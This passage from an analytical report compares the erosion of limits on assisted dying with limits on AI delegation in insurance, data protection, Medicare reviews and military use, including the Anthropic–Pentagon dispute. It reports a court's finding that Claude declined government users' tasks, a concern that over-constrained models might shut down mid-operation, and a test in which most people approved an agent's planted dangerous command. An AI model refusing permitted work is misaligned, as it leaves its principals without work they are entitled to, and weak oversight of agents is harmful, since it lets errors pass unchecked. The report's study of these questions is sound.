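Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls this, together with looser rules on reusing data to train AI, the biggest departure from EU data protection law since Brexit. British companies can receive personal data freely from the EU only while the European Commission considers British protection adequate. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that the government held back from a more sweeping overhaul for fear of losing this status. The Commission, an outside body able to restrict the flow of data, therefore helped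 keep the limit in place.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. At present, a company relying on Article 22's contract exception can struggle to show that automation is "necessary" if a human could make the decision, as is true of almost any loan application. The proposal would let the company use the exception even then. It would keep all three grounds in Article 22 but make this one much easier to meet.

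This change has not become law. In February 2026, the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, was still examining a draft, its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that by June the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply", as negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI half while the data half lagged behind. There is no sign that the EU has adopted the data half since, so the original Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

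The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that score credit, sort job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. One duty is to design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months, arguing that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

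According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators agreed on a timeline for the high-risk rules in early May. Member states confirmed the deal on 13 May. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gave 1 August as the date the changes would take effect, one day before the duties were due to begin. If the institutions kept to that date, companies have not yet had to follow the high-risk rules. The postponement resembles Canada's two delays over mental illness, except that those kept a restriction in force and this one delays a safeguard.

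### Algorithms and the denial of care

In the United States, the argument has been about automated denials of coverage. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing certain treatments. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is a leading seller of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled people.

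In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), they allege that the company overrode doctors' judgement using a model it knew had a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it isn't an error rate for all the model's predictions. Patients with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

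UnitedHealth replies that the model doesn't make coverage decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* says staff use it "as a guide" to the help a patient may need. But according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected. If that is right, the position resembles SCHUFA's, because a number largely determines a decision that a human formally makes. A European court would ask whether the staff drew strongly on the prediction, whereas the American court is mainly considering whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients.

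No court has yet ruled on what the algorithm did. In February 2025 a judge let the contract claims proceed and excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's slow appeals process. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a broad set of internal documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The two sides were still arguing over pretrial matters in August.

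In the meantime, official data give a partial picture. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests in June 2024 to admit Medicare Advantage patients to skilled nursing facilities. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, gives the largest insurers' figures for all medical services in 2025. The KFF figures in the table cover only non-urgent requests.

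| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility admission, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| The same, handled by naviHealth | 14% | Not given | 97% |
| All services, Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | Not given | 67% |
| All services, Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, 2025 | 14% | Not given | 47% |
| All services, individual plans on the federal marketplace, 2025 | 18% | Not given | 43% |

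Insurers denied about 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients or their doctors appealed about 22 of these denials and won about 21. Nobody contested the other 98 or so, so the reversal rate can't show how many of those were wrong.

The high reversal rate may have causes other than wrongful denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that insurers may grant appeals because those they reject go to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement can lower the plan's official quality rating. A first request may also have lacked documents that were supplied on appeal. The inspector general's report concerns admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about ending coverage for people already receiving care. naviHealth denied a larger share of requests than insurers that handled their own (11 per cent) or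 other contractors (9 per cent), but the report doesn't say that naviHealth's software caused the difference. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, told MedCity News (2026) that the data were out of date because insurers had since dropped millions of prior authorisation requirements.

Little is public about how long reviewers spend on each case. The main exception involves the insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system handled simple claims for care that patients had already received. The system may not have been AI, since it matched tests against a list of approved diagnoses, but the case shows that a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee careful review.

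### States reserve refusals for clinicians

California passed SB 1120 in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. Its sponsor, State Senator Josh Becker, cited data showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2 per cent of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025).

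Under *California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Any software used must be open to state inspection and must not rely solely on data about groups of patients. When an insurer refuses a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

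California law already allowed only clinicians to make these refusals. SB 1120 mainly reinforced that limit by making clear that insurers can't use software to get around it. It still doesn't set a minimum time that a clinician must spend on a case.

Other states followed with rules of varying strength. In 2025 Texas banned AI from making adverse decisions about medical necessity, Arizona required a clinician to review each request before the insurer refuses it, and Nebraska barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal. Maryland left more room for software but required it to use the patient's own clinical information. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states that passed laws in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Some of these laws take effect only in 2027 or 2028. Bills in Louisiana and New Hampshire failed.

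Utah lets AI systems renew prescriptions. From January 2027, however, its law will require anyone who refuses a request on medical grounds to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source, according to the National Law Review. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to let AI approve routine cases but leave refusals to humans.

These laws have a large gap because federal law largely shields Medicare Advantage plans from state regulation. SB 1120 would therefore not protect patients like those suing UnitedHealth. These patients depend on a 2024 federal rule, which allows insurers to use algorithms but requires them to consider each patient's circumstances and have a suitable professional review refusals. Later that year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, proposed also requiring automated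 systems to treat patients equitably, but it left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025.

### Medicare brings AI into its own reviews

Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, had required advance approval for only a short list of services. In January 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to review requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine. If a doctor doesn't request approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays it.

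Under WISeR, a human must still make any refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinician with relevant expertise must review each refusal, and that the agency wants to move towards "auto-approvals" wherever possible. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, from Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington, likewise says that AI can approve requests but can't deny them.

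The companies' pay is more contentious, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They earn nothing for a refusal that the patient overturns on appeal, and CMS audits their decisions. But *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. EFF, which published the article, is a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records and opposes automated refusals without strong safeguards. A contractor therefore has a reason to refuse doubtful requests, and it also pays for the clinician whose job is to question those refusals.

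GAO, Congress's audit office, concludes in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's usual contractors to the new companies. The usual contractors still issue the formal approval or denial, but they have to follow the companies' findings. CMS had said that the model changed no coverage rules, and GAO did not dispute this. But GAO found that changing who decides, how they decide and how they are paid could still change the outcome, and that the government should have submitted the plan to Congress first.

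Early in WISeR, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved, according to EFF. Traditional Medicare denied 22.9 per cent of requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so some difference is expected, but CMS told Virtix that the company's denials raised questions.

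Delays were also common. Companies were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. The University of Washington's hospitals told the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the model, that urgent approvals that used to take one day were taking 15 to 20. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes how Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road to get an injection that used to take one trip. The companies blamed most of the trouble on a rushed start. The records don't show how much of it the AI caused, and one vendor planned to approve every request automatically because its software wasn't finished.

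A planning document from June 2025 is stronger evidence for critics who expect expansion than the early failures are. It lists services that CMS might add later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, so officials were considering more urgent care before the trial began. CMS has not added any of these services, and it says in its published answers that the model is narrow and excludes emergencies and services where delay would put patients at substantial risk.

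Congress could still end the trial. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a Republican-led House committee voted in June to cut off the money, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. The current funding law, which lets WISeR continue, expires on 11 December 2026.

### Why the limits moved in opposite directions

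Policies to promote growth favoured looser rules on both sides of the Atlantic. The British and European changes were meant to lower companies' compliance costs and give them more freedom to use AI. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws, on the ground that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted by KFF Health News. Seven states, some Republican and some Democratic, passed their insurance laws after that.

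One reason the states held firm is that the patients harmed by denials were easy to identify. When an insurer refuses treatment, the patient gets a letter and has a doctor who disagrees with the decision. Doctors are well organised, and in a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 61 per cent said they worried that insurers' AI was increasing denials. Someone turned down for a loan may never learn that an algorithm decided, and no profession has the same motive to take up their case. In insurance, the most visible people are the patients whom the human check is meant to protect, whereas in Oregon they were the patients harmed by a waiting period.

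The insurance limit was also easier for insurers to accept because it applies only to refusals. They can still automate approvals, which make up most of their decisions. In a 2025 survey by insurance regulators, 68 per cent of companies selling individual health cover were using or exploring AI to approve requests, but only 12 per cent were using or exploring it to deny them. Article 22 applies to any significant decision, favourable or not, so far more businesses have a reason to want it changed.

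Visible victims don't always prevent attempts to loosen a limit, though. Liberties, a European civil rights group campaigning against the data half of the Omnibus, points to the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021, and the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 four years later. The scandal may have been a weak argument for keeping the rule as written, because the tax authority's algorithm selected families for officials to investigate. Since a human took part in those decisions, Article 22 would have helped the parents only if a court had considered the algorithm's role despite the official's formal approval, as the Court of Justice later did in the SCHUFA case.

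## Military AI: rules on human judgement and company bans on weapons work

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Yet of the decisions people might hand to machines, choosing whom to attack in war is closest in stakes to assisted dying, because nobody can reverse a mistake. Governments limit their own forces' use of autonomous weapons, and some AI companies limit how military customers use their products. The main American rule has barely changed since 2012, while the best-known company limits have mostly loosened since 2024.

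### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not ban autonomous weapons, but most needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops could use them.

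It also left "appropriate" undefined. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said the word was flexible and that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The Dutch euthanasia law relies on a similarly flexible word, "unbearable".

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version in January 2023 but kept its clause on human judgement. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated comparison that changing the clause's wording would have been very significant because it is central to the American position at the UN. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Defense Department programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

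One change did make the procedure lighter. The senior review has never covered human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. The 2023 text extended this exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. It was stricter in stating explicitly that an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. It also tied the use of AI in weapons to ethical principles the department had adopted in 2020.

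The senior review covers a type of weapon and isn't repeated for each attack. The deputy defence secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected that the revision kept the ambiguities of the 2012 text. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic added that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

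There is no public sign of a later revision to the directive. In July 2026 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing that the department should update its definitions. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command wouldn't change the rules by itself, but its staff and budget would give it reasons to favour wider use, which is Volokh's political power mechanism.

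### How long people look at each target

A requirement for human judgement means little if people have no time to exercise it. The best-known evidence comes from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, which the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet critical of Israel's military policy. The officers described a system called Lavender, which had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

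If 10 per cent of the whole list was wrong, the system marked about 3,700 people by mistake. That figure doesn't measure how many of them the army attacked.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

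Outsiders can't verify either account. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has not published records of how long reviewers took or how many names they rejected. The 20-second figure, even if accurate, covers only one step, and other staff may have spent longer on the same strike. If the officers are right, oversight weakened while human approval stayed in place. Their account resembles the normalisation of deviance, since one reassuring sample became a reason to stop looking closely.

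The American military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and similarly says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Without figures on review times and refusals, outsiders cannot tell how much judgement those decisions involve.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

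No such treaty was in force at the start of December 2026. If states agree on one under the convention, it will take effect only six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In November 2025, 156 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia were among the five that voted against.

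International law on war applies to autonomous weapons, but no international rule specifically limits their autonomy, so there is no such limit to erode. Countries are discussing whether to adopt a first one.

### OpenAI and Google rewrite their policies

AI companies had limits of their own, which they could change without asking anyone. The table compares two of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
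| OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024 | Banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among them | Bans using the service to harm oneself or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentions the military |
| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | Ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms | Contains no list of excluded uses, but promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |

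In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use but kept its ban on weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. OpenAI maintained that this complied with its policy because the systems were not designed to harm people. That reading may be fair, but it assumes that the ban does not cover defensive weapons. The January change widened what the written policy allowed, and the Anduril deal arguably relied on a more permissive reading of the remaining ban.

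Google had made its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When the company removed the pledge, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Critics of voluntary limits had warned about this kind of competitive pressure.

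Military contracts have since become normal for the leading AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records obtained through a lawsuit that show close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies with its AI model Claude since 2024. Its terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these bans applied, and in July 2025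 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new military platform and asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

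Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. In emails to the Pentagon, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The concern about reliability would weaken as models improve, so the ban on autonomous warfare may be temporary even on Anthropic's account. Better models wouldn't remove the objection to surveillance, because it depends on what the law permits.

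The Pentagon's case was mainly about who makes decisions about military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, objected to terms that went beyond the law. He wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it for permission to make an exception to a ban, and Michael later gave this as the basis for his complaint. He also wrote that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. That complaint concerned a remark by an Anthropic executive to another supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation in question.

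The Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the immediate dispute was more about whether a supplier may set such a limit than about a planned weapon.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. He warned that he would otherwise label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

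### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction that Breaking Defense (2026) called sweeping. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also found it hard to reconcile the security warning with an email Michael sent Amodei a day after the formal designation, which said "we are very close here".

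In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, disputes Lin's ruling. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

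The federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 statute on supply chain security. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges noted that Claude had more than once declined tasks requested by government users, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

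On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government.

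The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the outcome. By early September it had moved 90 per cent of that work, according to Constantin, and it expected to move the rest by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Whether war and competition push harder than medicine

The table sorts the military changes into the same categories as the medical ones.

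| Change | Kind |
|---|---|
| The 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from senior review | Lighter procedure |
| The 2023 directive spells out when an altered weapon needs a new review | Tightening, or at least clarification |
| OpenAI ends its general ban on military use | Wider criteria |
| Google removes its weapons pledge | Wider criteria |
| The Pentagon requires "any lawful use" in AI contracts | Wider criteria |
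| Anthropic offers to drop most of its restrictions but keeps two | Wider criteria, in part |
| Israeli officers approve targets in about 20 seconds, if their accounts are right | Weaker oversight |
| The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command | Probably growth in use |

Assisted dying laws also faced pressure from looser rules elsewhere, but Victoria risked little more than looking too strict compared with Queensland. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. The directive's exemptions already reflect this risk, since they cover attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each response. A company that refuses weapons work can also lose the contract to a rival.

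War can also make courts more cautious. In April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Quebec judge who struck down Canada's foreseeable-death requirement had no comparable concern about a war to weigh.

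Military limits don't necessarily fall faster. Google's pledge lasted more than six and a half years, longer than the Canadian requirement, and the directive's clause on human judgement has lasted fourteen. But the clause is weak evidence of restraint, because it is loose enough to permit most of what commanders might want. Competition also can't fully explain the break with Anthropic. The United States was already competing with China in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company, whose terms contained both bans. The department then changed its policy on contracts, and a different defence secretary might have left the terms alone.

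The procedure for removing a limit differs more clearly. Canada needed a court ruling and an act of Parliament to drop its requirement, with public debate at each stage, while OpenAI and Google only had to edit a web page to remove their limits.

### When the customer objects

Anthropic's two bans show that a company can keep a voluntary limit under heavy pressure. Anthropic estimates that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the bans restricted only what the Pentagon could do with Claude. They were also purely contractual, and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude, so even while the agreement lasted, the bans depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

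Anthropic's refusal was less effective because other suppliers were willing to do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor's contract. OpenAI's decision in 2024 to allow military work may therefore have helped weaken Anthropic's position two years later, much as one Australian state's looser law became an argument for changing another's. The effect is uncertain, because xAI or Google could have taken the work instead. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, but in a personal capacity, and their employers kept their contracts.

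A supplier has more bargaining power if its product is hard to replace. In April, weeks after the government had called Anthropic a security threat, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. The government's interest in the model gave Anthropic some influence, but only until a rival could offer an equivalent.

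Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A win would make it safer for a company to refuse but wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to accept its limits. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

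## What the cases share, and whether assisted dying is a fair comparison

The table compares the three groups of assisted dying laws and the four cases of AI delegation on five kinds of change that people describe as loosening. The last column shows tightening.

| Case | Wider criteria | Wider reading | Lighter procedure | Weaker oversight | Growth in use | Tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
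| Netherlands and Belgium | Belgium admits children (2014); Dutch policy covers ages one to twelve (2024) | Dementia; the combined ailments of old age | Belgian advance declarations stop expiring (2020) | Possible: Dutch committees find fewer breaches per case | Large | Stricter Dutch standard for carrying out the procedure (2025) |
| Canada | Death need no longer be foreseeable (2021) | A court interprets "reasonably foreseeable" broadly (2017) | Parliament drops the ten-day wait and second witness (2021) | No clear evidence | Large | Heavier checks for people who aren't dying (2021) |
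| Oregon and later laws | Victoria votes for twelve months for all illnesses (2025) | Disputed | Shorter waits in several US states and Victoria | Possible: quicker assessments in Oregon | Large | Victoria bars practitioners who would benefit from the death (2025) |
| Utah prescriptions | An AI system may write new acne prescriptions (2026) | Suggested by one company | Planned, but not reached at the last report | Some data collection postponed | Two more companies may renew prescriptions | Separate reviews for each drug group; two drugs removed |
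| Coding agents | No written limit to widen | No written limit to reinterpret | Automatic approval becomes the default (2026) | Most testers approve a dangerous command | Longer runs | A second model screens actions, which helps users who had stopped checking |
| Data protection and health insurance | UK permits most automated decisions (2026) | None found | EU agrees to postpone human oversight duties (2026) | Suspected at some insurers | Medicare trial brings in AI reviews | SCHUFA ruling (2023); US state laws on refusals |
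| Military AI | OpenAI and Google drop bans; the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" | OpenAI's work on drone defence, arguably | More weapons skip senior review (2023) | Alleged in Israel | New US command planned | Altered weapons need a new review (2023) |

Every case in the table includes some tightening, so none loosened steadily. The criteria widened in every case except coding agents, where no written rule specified which kinds of action an agent could take. Procedures became lighter almost as often. The exception so far is Utah, where doctors were still checking each of Doctronic's renewals in advance at the last public report.

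Wider reading of the rules and weaker oversight look rarer, but they are harder to see. Outsiders know about the wider reading of the Dutch law because the review committees publish the kinds of cases doctors approve. Few users of AI publish anything similar. The clearest evidence of weak oversight comes from Anthropic's experiment with a planted command, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of a euthanasia review committee or an insurer's medical staff.

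The speed of change depended less on the subject than on who could change the rule. Canada's Parliament took under five years to drop its main criterion for assisted dying, Victoria's took eight to loosen its law, and Belgium's took twelve to extend its law to children. Oregon's first important amendment came after 22 years. The British restriction on automated decisions lasted almost eight years, well within that range. Change came faster where no legislature had to vote. Utah's AI office went from prescription renewals to new prescriptions in about ten months, and Anthropic made auto mode the default five months after launching it. Google is a partial exception, because it could have deleted its weapons pledge at any time but kept it for more than six years.

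Institutions refused a further step far more often than they took back an earlier one. The Dutch "completed life" bill has not become law, Canada has twice put off MAID for mental illness, and New South Wales and Western Australia left their laws unchanged after reviewing them. The few reversals were mostly small or unfinished. Australia's federal parliament overrode the Northern Territory's law in the 1990s. Utah took two drugs off Doctronic's list. Alberta has passed a law, not yet in force in June, that would undo Canada's 2021 expansion within the province. A limit that has been widened will therefore probably stay wide, even if the next proposal fails.

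### The selection problem

These cases are well known, and a list of well-known cases will overrepresent change because rules that stay the same get little coverage. Canada is famous because its law changed quickly, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because it ended in court. The table is also biased toward finding erosion, because it has 35 boxes for loosening and anyone who follows a law for twenty years will find something to put in most of them. The AI cases are recent, and a practice that starts from nothing can only grow. The number of filled boxes is therefore poor evidence of how often limits erode, and the reasons for each change matter more.

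### What pushed the limits

Courts did the most to widen assisted dying. In Canada, patients excluded by a limit challenged it and won, and in the Netherlands the Supreme Court accepted both psychiatric suffering and unclear advance requests. In AI cases so far, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice extended a restriction in the SCHUFA case, and the rulings in Anthropic's case left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

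Legislatures moved in both directions in both fields, but professional habits differ. Dutch doctors are often stricter than their law requires, while programmers approve almost every request from an AI agent. One likely reason is volume. Euthanasia is a rare and grave act for which a doctor is personally accountable, whereas a programmer may see dozens of requests in an afternoon. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also predicts that frequent requests will wear down scrutiny, and adds that some organisations may keep a human in the chain mainly to absorb the blame. If volume is the reason, the Dutch review committees, with their heavy caseloads, resemble the programmers more than the doctors do.

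The largest difference is commercial pressure, which played almost no visible part in the assisted dying cases but appears in most of the AI ones. It is hard to resist because a limit on suppliers fails as soon as one supplier drops it. If ten companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a ban and decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so a customer who needs only one willing company will probably find one. Assisted dying laws don't depend on each other in this way, so Oregon's six-month limit stays in force whatever Belgium does.

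Imitation played a part in both fields. Victoria loosened its law partly because its neighbours' laws were looser, and Utah could adapt its first AI contract for later companies.

Some of these limits eroded without a slippery slope. Google dropped its weapons pledge because of competition, and Britain relaxed its rule on automated decisions to help business. Refusing an earlier concession would not have prevented either change. In Belgium, Australia and Claude Code, however, an earlier permission probably did help cause the later one.

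### Patients ask for themselves

Colburn (2022), in *Disability‐based arguments against assisted dying laws*, argues for legalisation because each person must decide what makes their own life worth living. Patients whom a law's limits exclude can use the same argument to claim access for themselves. Most limits on AI protect someone other than the person who wants to delegate, such as a loan applicant, an insured patient or a civilian near a target. These people rarely ask for a machine to decide. Patients in Utah, and programmers who use agents on their own work, are closer to the assisted dying case because they choose the system and bear much of the risk.

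The comparison with assisted dying is too pessimistic in one way, because personal autonomy was a strong argument for expansion in Canada but gives little reason to loosen most limits on AI. It is too optimistic in another, because the people harmed by looser limits may have no say in the decision and may never learn that a machine made it.

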